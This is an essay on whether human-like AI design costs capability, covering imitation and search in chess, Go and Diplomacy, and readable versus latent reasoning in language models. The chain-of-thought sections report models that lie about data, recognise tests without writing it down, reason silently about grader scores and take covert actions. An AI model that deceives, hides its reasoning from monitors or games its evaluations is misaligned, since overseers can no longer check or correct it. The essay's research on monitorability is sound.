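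Imitating humans makes Maia a much weaker player. Twelve million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to a superhuman level. Maia learned from just as many human games, but the version that imitates players rated about 1900, who are good amateurs, is weaker than they are. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts the shortfall at hundreds of Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Maia plays the move that looks most natural without calculating what happens next, while a strong player does both.

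Making a program weaker doesn't make it human-like, either. Online chess sites often create easier opponents by limiting how many moves ahead an engine searches. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish limited this way, the strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. The shallow versions lost more games, but they didn't make the mistakes people make. A developer who limits an AI's capability to make it more predictable could easily end up with an AI that is weaker but no more predictable.

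The Maia team also tried adding tree search, which made the program 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting human moves. This apparent conflict between strength and human-likeness turned out to depend on how the search was set up.

### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob and colleagues gave a program two aims at once: to choose good moves and to stay close to what people would do. Suppose that in some position Q(a) is the expected value of move a, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would play it, as estimated by a network trained on human games. The program chooses its own probabilities π(a) to maximise

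expected value − λ × divergence from the human policy,

or, in symbols, Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the program plays exactly as people do. The number λ sets the penalty for differing from human play. If the values Q are fixed, the best π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), which raises or lowers each move's human probability according to how good the move is.

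For example, take a position with three moves, where the value is the chance of winning:

| Move | Value | Human probability | Program at λ = 0.5 | Program at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the usual move | 0.50 | 60% | 54% | 10% |
| B, a less common move | 0.60 | 35% | 39% | 44% |
| C, a rare move | 0.70 | 5% | 7% | 46% |
| Average chance of winning | | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.636 |

At λ = 0.5 the program plays almost exactly like a person and is hardly any stronger. At λ = 0.05 it mostly avoids the usual move. It still plays B nearly as often as C, because people play B seven times as often as C, which makes up for most of C's higher value. With no penalty it would always play C and win 70% of the time.

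By the same formula, a strong tie to human play weakens the program only a little when people already consider the good options, but a lot when the best option is one that almost nobody would think of. Suppose there were a fourth move that people play a million times less often than A. For the program to play it as often as A, its value would have to exceed A's by λ times the natural logarithm of a million, or about 13.8λ. At λ = 0.05 that is 0.69, so the move would have to turn a nearly lost game into a nearly won one. At λ = 0.5 the required advantage is 6.9, which is impossible because a chance of winning can't exceed 1.

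For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search, which makes nearly the same trade-off implicitly. One of its settings controls how much the search relies on the human-trained network, so it serves the same purpose as λ. With a good setting, search raised Maia's accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated about 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, it raised a human-trained network's accuracy at predicting professionals' moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. The search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the original network while still predicting human moves better than it did.

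This makes sense if people search too. The improvement in prediction was only 0.2 points for players rated about 1100, who probably calculate less. When the researchers loosened the tie to human play too far, accuracy fell below that of the original network in both games. The programs therefore became both stronger and more human-like up to a point, beyond which they became stronger but less human-like. The gains in strength were measured against the imitation network, which is a weak starting point, and not against a top engine.

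*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) later tested how far this range extends, using Allie, a program trained on 91 million human games. Allie predicts what move a person would play and how long they would think about it, and it searches for longer where a person would think for longer. Versions of Allie and Maia played 7,483 games against people online. Against opponents rated 2500, which is better than 99.6% of players on the site, Allie performed at a level of 2136 without search, 2318 with the same amount of search at every move, and 2528 with human-like timing. The average amount of search was the same in the last two cases. Allie correctly predicted 55.9% of human moves with either kind of search, and 55.7% without.

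In this case, copying a human habit made the program stronger without using more computation. Allie learned only from people and roughly matched the best opponents it met, which is the outcome Cognitive Emulation is meant to achieve in other fields. But players complained that it blundered late in games, and a rating of 2528 is still well below those of the best engines, which are far stronger than any person.

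Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results in *Chessformer*. They designed a network that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns how the squares relate as the position changes. They trained one family of these networks, Maia-3, to predict people's moves, and it reached 57.1% accuracy with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. They trained another to win, and it made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. Leela then beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

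Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. That is true of the architecture, which helped with both. But Maia-3 and Leela's network are different networks with different training, so the results don't show that one network could predict people as well as Maia-3 and also play as well as Leela. The design they share resembles a chessboard rather than a human mind. For anyone proposing a human-like architecture, this suggests that in chess, whether a network plays like people or plays well depends mainly on what developers train it to do.

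### When the other players are people

In chess and Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a program can do well without understanding its opponent. In principle, self-play can find a strategy that won't lose on average, whatever the other side does. This guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate, because many sets of conventions may work and people use only a few of them. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which needs to follow human customs rather than a solution it worked out by driving with copies of itself.

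The board game Diplomacy is a good test. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. Only one can win outright, but winning is almost impossible without help from others. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they must signal their intentions through moves such as supporting a neighbour's army.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. It was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, a single program trained on human data did very badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed against six programs trained on human data. DORA had learned to play well among copies of itself, and that skill didn't carry over to opponents that played more like humans.

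In Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments, search regularised fairly strongly towards human play (λ = 0.1) predicted people's orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. Search with much weaker regularisation (λ = 0.001) predicted people's orders better than unregularised search did and scored about 5% higher.

A tournament with human players gave a similar result. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined the penalty with self-play to train two versions of a program called Diplodocus. They then ran 200 games, each with one program and six people who didn't know which player was the program. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus came first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd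 with an average of 13%, slightly less than the one-seventh that an evenly matched player would expect.

With only 50 games per program, the margins of error are about four percentage points, too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The difference between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. Each also picked a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

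Diplodocus was not especially human-like in its own choices, though. While planning, it modeled the players as a mixture of more and less human-like types, but it chose its own orders with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn. At that setting, if people give one order a million times less often than another, Diplodocus is equally likely to choose either when the rarer order's expected score is only about 0.0014 higher. Much of the benefit seems to have come from modeling other players as human-like rather than from playing like a human itself.

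The experiments also support Steven Byrnes's worry that reinforcement learning can reduce the human-likeness a system gets from imitation. One of Diplodocus's opponents started from human play and then trained by self-play without a penalty for departing from it. Its choices became less like people's during training, and in a mixed group of programs it scored 15%, about half of Diplodocus's score. The version of Diplodocus with the stronger tie to human play improved its score during training while still predicting people well. Developers apparently have to keep rewarding human-likeness if they want it to last through reinforcement learning.

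There is less evidence about the full game, in which players negotiate in words. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) analyses 4,000 games between people and finds that tactics such as building rapport and offering reassurance help predict who does well. Language models initially used different tactics from people, and further training on human examples made their tactics more similar. The researchers didn't test whether this helped the models win, and it might not, since a tactic that is associated with success among people may work less well when a machine copies it.

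### Human-like vision

Sutton's history of computer vision suggests that hand-built human ideas about seeing are a dead end, but it leaves open whether networks that learn from data come to see as people do. *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Fel et al., 2022) compared 84 image-recognition networks with people by checking which parts of a picture each relied on to identify an object. The more accurate networks tended to rely on less human-like features, so as networks became more accurate, they were becoming worse models of human vision.

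The same study also found a way to avoid this apparent capability cost. When the researchers trained networks with a penalty for relying on different parts of the picture than people do, the networks became both more human-like and more accurate. The conflict came from how developers had been training networks, and the study found no sign that accurate recognition required a non-human strategy.

Muttenthaler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about internal representations in *Nature* in 2025. People organise concepts at several levels. They see a spaniel as similar to a terrier, and both as more like a fish than a hammer. Vision networks capture some of these levels better than others. The researchers trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's judgements of similarity, then used it to adjust existing vision networks. The adjusted networks matched people's judgements more closely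 and generalised better, including to images unlike those they had trained on.

Both studies gave the networks extra information from people, so they don't compare designs with equal resources. A stricter test would give an unrestricted network extra data of another kind that cost as much to collect. The results of Muttenthaler and colleagues are also quite compatible with "The Bitter Lesson", because their networks had learned from huge numbers of images before being refined with human judgements. And human-like representations are a fairly mild restriction, because a network can group animals as people do and still use that knowledge in ways no person would.

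### When the cost is large, small or negative

Making a system human-like is likely to reduce its capability substantially in fields where it could practise without people, a computer can score the results, and the best solutions are ones that people rarely consider. Go and chess meet all three conditions. Parts of programming and mathematics come close, because software can run a test or check a proof. In such fields, a system that need not be human-like can keep improving long after it has run out of human examples.

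A system that matches people's choices, including their mistakes, also cannot play at a superhuman level. Developers who want a superhuman system to remain human-like would therefore have to look for the resemblance in its representations or reasoning steps, which the game experiments did not measure.

Up to the level of human experts, an AI can be human-like with little loss of capability. Pure imitation loses a lot of strength, but Allie recovered most of it with modest search and stayed just as human-like. This is encouraging for proposals that aim only for human-level capability. But the evidence comes from one game with clear rules and tens of millions of recorded examples, and few jobs leave such a complete record of what people did and how long they thought about it.

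The measured cost can be negative when success depends on fitting in with people, or when human data corrects a weakness left by ordinary training. This doesn't make the gap C(r) − H(r) negative. DORA was unrestricted, but it wasn't the best unrestricted program for playing with people. Developers who care only about performance can copy whichever human features help and ignore the rest. The result might resemble Diplodocus, which predicts people well but gives very little weight to what a person would do when choosing its own moves.

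## Measuring the capability cost of reasoning in human language

Language model developers already must choose between readable reasoning and a possible gain in capability. People can read the steps a reasoning model writes before it answers, but the model could instead do that work in internal numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and it may be faster or more powerful. Conjecture's requirement is much stricter than readability, because a model can reason in plain English without taking the steps a person would take. But any design that writes out human steps also writes readable words, so if reasoning in words reduces capability, it would do so in Conjecture's design too.

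### How a model reasons with and without words

A language model converts each token of text into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks a token. It adds that token to the text and starts again at the first layer.

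A single pass through a model's layers allows only a limited number of steps in a row, a limit researchers call depth. To take more steps, the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back as input for the next step, producing notes known as the chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* explains that in a standard model, a result from an upper layer can get back to the lower layers only through a visible token. A long enough calculation therefore has to leave a trace in the text.

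Latent reasoning gives the model another way back to the bottom. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes one kind, in which the model:

1. reads the question and produces a vector at the top layer;
2. feeds that vector, sometimes after a learned adjustment, back into the bottom layer as if it were the next token;
3. repeats this a set number of times without writing anything;
4. goes back to choosing tokens and writes the answer.

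A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, is less drastic. It runs the same layers several times before each token, so it still writes text but can do more computation between words. Hybrids include "soft tokens", which blend the vectors of several candidate words in proportion to their probabilities, and the design in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), which carries the top-layer vector forward along with each written token.

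*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests comparing these designs by the longest sequence of elementary calculations a system can do without passing through ordinary text. For a standard model, this is roughly the number of layers × (4 log₂ of the vector's length + log₂ of the text's length + 17). With 40 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, it is 40 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 3,280. Writing more steps doesn't raise the figure, because the count restarts at every token. Running all the layers twice per token doubles it to 6,560, and 1,000 latent steps raise it to about 3.3 million. No open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

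### How much more a vector can hold

Latent reasoning is appealing because, by a rough calculation, a vector has room for far more information than a token. In a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much.

The usable difference is far smaller, partly because models don't depend on every digit. The news site The Insider describes an experiment in which researchers at Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft replaced a model's internal representations of text with a much simpler code that recorded only each word and its role in the sentence. The model's performance fell by at most 2.36%. A second network that reconstructed sentences from the representations did better with the simplified version, in one case improving from 71% to 96%,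 so some of the original detail seems to have been noise. But these representations were of text the model had read, and intermediate steps in a proof might need more detail.

A standard model also carries forward more than its tokens. Its upper layers can still use the vectors that lower layers produced for earlier tokens, so each new token only has to carry what the lower layers need. A model can also write many tokens, while *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that existing latent methods typically use only about 10 vectors. By the same crude count, one vector holds about 3,900 times as much as one token, but 10 vectors hold only about 39 times as much as 1,000 written tokens.

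A vector may still have one advantage, because it can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written token commits the model to one word. Only experiments can show how much this helps the model.

### What DeepSeek gave up for readability

The Chinese company DeepSeek measured part of the capability lost by making a model's reasoning readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place, but its reasoning was otherwise unrestricted. DeepSeek suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit the model, which is a form of the weak objection. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched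 between English and Chinese.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning and added a reward for sticking to one language. This reward was simply the share of words in the target language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning.

If the target language is English and 800 of an answer's 1,000 words are in English, the model gets a language reward of 0.8 on top of its other rewards. DeepSeek's algorithm samples 16 answers to each question and scores each against the group's average, so the language reward matters only when the answers differ in their share of English. Once all 16 are entirely in English, it adds the same amount to each and cancels out. So, like the penalty that keeps a game program close to human moves, the language reward affects the model mainly when there is something to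 gain by departing from human practice.

DeepSeek tested the reward separately on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language stayed consistent throughout training, its mathematics scores were about the same as without the reward, and its coding scores were slightly worse. But the reward depends only on word counts, not on whether the words mean anything, so fluent English nonsense would receive the full reward.

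*Think Natively* (2025) found a similar loss of capability in a 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded for reasoning and answering in the language of the question. Without that reward, the model was more accurate but answered everything in English. Many people can read English, so the loss came from requiring a particular language rather than from requiring readable reasoning. The model was presumably better at English because it had seen more of it.

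Reasoning written in English can still be unclear. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes OpenAI's o3 model writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" while it decided to lie about scientific data. Every word is English, so DeepSeek's reward would not have discouraged this. A stricter reward for clear prose might, but it could also teach a model to write reasoning that scores well while the reasoning that determines its answer happens elsewhere. Redwood Research advises caution about any training on the chain of thought for this reason, and OpenAI tries to avoid it entirely.

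### What latent reasoning has achieved

Much of the current work started with an experiment called Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought". In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) began with written solutions and gradually replaced parts of them with vectors during training. The resulting model could explore several branches of a problem at once, whereas a model reasoning in writing would commit to one too early. Coconut beat written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of search.

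A follow-up suggests that the difference can be in ability and not just speed. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compared five models on an extended version of ProsQA, a set of logic problems. One answered directly, one wrote out its steps, one got extra computing time from blank "pause" tokens, and two used latent methods based on Coconut. The two latent models did best on problems with more steps than any in their training, even though that training included no worked solutions. This is the best evidence here that reasoning in words can limit what a model can solve, but it comes from a kind of puzzle that suits parallel search unusually well.

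Latent reasoning has been harder to make work on school mathematics, which is usually tested with GSM8K, a collection of word problems. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, published in June 2026, notes that earlier latent methods matched written reasoning on GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, but fell further behind as models got larger. The paper introduces a looped design called LOTUS, which matched written reasoning at 3 billion parameters. LOTUS finished the thinking phase 2.5 times faster than written reasoning when the written steps were short mathematical expressions, and 6.9 times faster when they were full sentences. Much of the larger speedup comes from the extra words that sentences need to express arithmetic.

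In October 2026, *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) compared several methods on speed and accuracy, answering one question at a time on a single chip. FLaRe is its own method:

| Method | Accuracy, as a share of written reasoning's | Speed, relative to written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 100% | 1.0 |
| CODI | 94% | 2.0 |
| PCCoT | 91% | 3.9 |
| FLaRe | 97% | 3.9 |

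The best of these methods is slightly less accurate but answers about four times as fast. FLaRe's lead over KaVa, another latent method, was 6.9 points at half a billion parameters and 2.6 points at one billion, and had nearly disappeared by three billion, so an advantage measured on a small model may not hold for larger ones. The speeds could also differ for a company that runs thousands of questions through each chip at once.

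Two other papers report further gains. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) refines a fixed set of vectors together instead of producing them one after another, and its method gave the fastest answers of those it tested. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) lets the number of latent steps vary and trains the model to take into account how much computation it uses. It reports a better balance of accuracy and efficiency than written reasoning.

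Latent and written reasoning may also work best together. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) tested a looped model with and without a written chain of thought on five demanding benchmarks. Writing raised one score from 35.4 to 62.3 and another from 86.9 to 93.5, while the other three rose by about 3 or 4 points. The version that wrote had extra training, which may explain some of the improvement. The best number of extra loops was one, and looping and writing together improved scores by more than the sum of their separate gains. If this holds for bigger models, a developer looking for the highest score would use only a little looping and still have the model write out a long chain of thought.

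All of these comparisons are small by the standards of the leading models. For instance, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut and CODI on models of at most 4 billion parameters. A method that uses about 10 vectors on a school maths problem also hasn't been tested on anything like the problems for which R1-Zero wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens.

### What the leading developers do now

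Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reasoning in human language offers a rare, if imperfect, opportunity to spot an AI's intent to misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, went further in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026). It advised developers to prefer, all else equal, designs that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, at least until researchers can learn as much by looking inside the model.

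OpenAI soon moved slightly in the other direction. Shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance while exposing less of its thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, can also make models considerably cheaper to run, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as Hashim reports.

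A doubling of depth is far smaller than the thousandfold increase that full latent reasoning would allow, but depth has grown so slowly in ordinary models that Redwood Research considers a doubling equivalent to years of normal scaling. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competitors could copy the technique and take it further.

Astra still reasons in text, but the text is less informative than it used to be. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls preserving the ability to monitor reasoning a core goal. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) gives several reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their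 own reasoning, and better initial training has made them much smarter even when they don't write anything down. Pachocki doesn't list architecture, but Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that the trend has continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose written reasoning was less informative in some of OpenAI's tests.

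Less public information is available about OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its Claude Mythos Preview model, treats "opaque reasoning" as a separate capability to assess. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma refines text alongside vectors that people can't read. Its researchers argue that they can often work out what these vectors represent, but Redwood Research doubts that such methods can fully replace readable reasoning, especially in larger models. The news site Mynet, relaying earlier reports, says Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both discussed recurrent depth, but this doesn't mean either uses it in its leading models.

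### When the words leave something out

Readable reasoning would be of little use if it were unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Researchers still disagree about what chains of thought show, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes. There is now good evidence that chains of thought can leave out important information.

Anthropic developed a tool that translates a model's internal vectors into English. One network describes a vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to capture what the vector contains. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 in a test where the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The model refused to blackmail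 him and gave ethical reasons, without writing that the situation might be a test. But the tool's descriptions of the model's internal state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected that the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time, but in most evaluations the written reasoning almost never mentioned it. The tool could be wrong in individual cases, because a description can help rebuild a vector without accurately describing what the model is doing. Still, the gap is too consistent to dismiss easily. AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also found cases during the training of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model reasoned internally about how a grader would score it and wrote none of this down. In about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning,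 a mistake had let the reward code see the chain of thought. Anthropic doesn't know how much this contributed.

Other evidence shows that the words do influence models' actions. The Decoder also describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that edited the reasoning of models that suspected they were being tested. The models took covert actions more often when researchers removed the suspicion and less often when they added it.

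Written reasoning is therefore a partial record, and it should be most complete when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing. A model can easily recognise a test without writing anything down, but it would struggle to plan a long cyberattack that way. However, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) finds that the length of task leading models can complete with no chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. So readable reasoning will become less informative even if every developer keeps the standard architecture. This weakens the case for giving up a lot to preserve it. But it doesn't make latent reasoning any safer, because a latent model has the same hidden computation and can chain far more of it together.

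### What cost would justify giving it up

A developer can often make up for slower reasoning by buying more computing power. According to the Russian business site Инк, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. When this works, the developer spends more money and time to keep the reasoning readable, but doesn't have to give up any capability. A fourfold saving on school maths problems, with slightly worse answers, is a poor reason to give up the ability to read a model's reasoning.

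There would be good reason to give up readable reasoning if a latent model as large as today's leading ones solved important problems that a readable model couldn't solve even with several times the computing power. The ProsQA results are weak evidence that such problems exist, at least among puzzles that need a lot of search. Speed alone could also justify the change in jobs where a late answer is useless, such as steering a vehicle, though a developer could build a specialised system for those jobs and leave its general model readable.

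None of the experiments above comes close to testing this, because they don't compare large models with equal budgets for training and use, and they don't cover projects that take days, where a mistake in an unreadable step could go unnoticed for a long time. Small amounts of looping need a separate measurement, because they might improve performance usefully with only a small loss of readability. Outsiders can't judge that trade-off unless developers say how deep their models are and how much the extra depth improves performance. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to report depth with outside verification and to explain how they weigh performance against readability. It wants the reports to cover internal prototypes as well as released models, since a company can drop an unreadable design much more easily before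 it has built a product on it.

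## Judging whether a human-like system could become superhuman

The losses measured in games and in readable reasoning are relevant only to the weak objection, because a developer might make up for them by using more resources. The strong objection is that H(r), the best performance of a human-like design with resources r, stays below the superhuman level S however large r is.

A system could exceed people by thinking faster, by working in larger numbers or by thinking better. Speed and numbers depend mostly on hardware, so they pose little difficulty for a human-like design. It is much less clear whether such a design could think better than the best people.

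### Thinking faster and working in large numbers

Suppose a developer has a human-like system that works at the level of a human expert, makes 10,000 copies of it and runs each at 50 times human speed. In a calendar year the copies do

10,000 × 50 = 500,000 expert-years of work.

That figure doesn't account for any losses. The copies have to tell one another what they are doing, and if this takes 30% of their time, 350,000 expert-years remain.

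Tasks that the copies must do in sequence can reduce the figure far more. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If workers can share out a fraction f of a job, then n workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 99% of a project can be divided among workers, the remaining 1% takes as long with 10,000 copies of the system as with one, so 10,000 copies finish the project only about 99 times faster than a single copy would. Each copy runs at 50 times human speed, so together they do about 4,950 expert-years of work on that project in a year.

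| Share of the project done in sequence | Expert-years of work a year | The same, if coordination takes 30% of the copies' time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 350,000 |
| 0.1% | 45,500 | 43,800 |
| 1% | 4,950 | 4,930 |
| 10% | 500 | 499 |

Coordination hardly matters once even 1% of the project is sequential, because most of the copies are idle most of the time. Large numbers of copies are therefore better for covering a whole field than for speeding up one project, and a sensible developer would spread them across many projects. A hundred teams of 100 copies, each with its own project, would together do about 251,000 expert-years of work a year, even if 1% of every project were sequential.

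Faster thinking can't shorten every delay. If a project would take an expert ten years, and one of those years is spent waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, the project will still take at least a year, however many fast copies work on it.

Even after heavy losses, this workforce would produce far more than any individual. If S is a standard for results by a deadline, copies of leading experts from nearly every field would probably meet it. The strong objection would then fail once someone built expert-level human-like systems and could afford to run enough of them.

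A defender of the objection could reply that this is just a very large company. Sotala discusses a similar view, that organisations are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. He answers that an organisation can add people but can't make them think faster, and that it becomes less efficient and easier for small groups to hijack as it grows.

The better reply is that speed and numbers don't improve the thinking itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a mind that only gets faster doesn't count as more intelligent. Suppose an expert has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting on a certain idea in a year's work. A workforce that does 500,000 expert-years of work each year should hit on it about five times a year. The real rate would be lower, because copies of one mind tend to overlook the same things. But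 if the idea is one that kind of mind can't think of, the chance is zero and extra copies don't help. The strong objection is more interesting as a claim about such ideas.

### Chalmers on methods that can be extended

Chalmers uses "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, which is close to what superhuman general intelligence means here. He argues that human-level AI would soon lead to AI+ if developers built the human-level AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is likely to be extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. So is direct programming, because almost every program has room for improvement.

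Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Chalmers notes that getting better at reproduction would not give us more intelligent children. He thinks brain emulation has the same problem, because making an accurate emulation more accurate would copy the same person more faithfully without making the copy more intelligent. Emulation alone would therefore not be enough to reach AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans. But emulations running fast or in large clusters could help researchers find another route to it, and researchers might also modify the emulations to make them more intelligent.

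So the most thoroughly human-like design also has the clearest limit on its capability. Less thoroughly human-like designs don't obviously share that limit. Developers could give a system with a brain-like learning algorithm more memory or practice than any person gets. Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation, which engineers would program from parts they understand, looks extendible by Chalmers's definition. That may be why Conjecture has to deliberately keep the system's capability within the human range. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen goes further, claiming that human-like AI would be easy to scale up.

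Chalmers considers two reasons progress might stop at the human level. People might be as intelligent as anything can be, or they might be at a local peak, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. He finds neither very plausible. But the local peak deserves more attention for human-like designs, because a developer who insists on human-likeness can only search near that peak, while one without this restriction can start somewhere else.

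Each improvement might also be smaller than the last. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and then 2.5%. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would level off about 21% above the starting point. That is far too little to reach what Chalmers calls AI++, which is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. A 21% gain could still take a human-like system past the best experts, which would defeat the strong objection.

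### Which advantages leave a mind human-like

Sotala's list of the advantages that digital minds might have over people covers both "uploads", which are emulations of particular people, and AIs that need not resemble people at all. It has four groups: better hardware, self-improvement, better cooperation and freedom from human handicaps. Sotala doesn't sort the advantages by how far each would take a mind from human thinking, but the main ones divide up fairly naturally:

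| Advantage | What it mainly improves | Would the mind still think as people do? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | Speed | Yes |
| Copying a trained mind instead of raising a child for decades | Numbers | Yes |
| Replacing a tired copy with one saved while rested | Amount of work | Yes |
| Copies with no self-interest, which cooperate perfectly | Numbers | Only partly |
| Passing skills directly from one mind to another | Breadth | Mostly |
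| More working memory | Quality | Less so |
| Fewer biases | Quality | Less so |
| New mental modules and senses | Quality | No |

Most of the advantages that keep a system's thinking human-like let it do more work or give it more breadth, while most of those that improve the quality of its thinking also make it less human-like. One of Sotala's examples is a new sense proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a "codic cortex" for perceiving computer code. Just as we see a blue object as blue in yellow or red light, a codic cortex would recognise two differently written programs as the same procedure. A mind with this sense might be a superb programmer, but nobody could understand its work by imagining themselves doing it.

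Keeping a system's algorithms human-like could also limit its performance. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. A developer who could improve only the hardware would have missed most of the gain. However, this is one well-defined problem, and general reasoning may not improve nearly as much.

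Many of the advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, and Sotala expects uploads to be harder in both respects than AIs designed to be understandable. This is awkward for proposals like Conjecture's, because if people can read and check every part of a system to control it, they or the system itself can also work out how to make it smarter.

### How a model can beat the people it imitates

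A system that learns by imitating people can sometimes surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Transcendence* by training small language models only on records of online chess games between players rated below a certain level. The models learned to predict the next character in the record without seeing a board or being told the rules.

The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only at a low "temperature". At this setting, a model nearly always picks its most probable move instead of sampling moves in proportion to their probability.

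Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of seven bad moves at random. A model that copies these proportions also finds the best move 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, when every player faces the same positions, a model that copies the players' average can never outscore the best of them. But each bad move gets only 10%, so the best move is still the most common, and a low-temperature model, which in effect takes a vote among the players, plays it every time. If 40% of the players fell for the same blunder, the model would play the blunder instead.

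In actual games, the low temperature raised the model's chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position. The gain was much larger in a few positions, presumably those where a weak player's blunder would decide the game.

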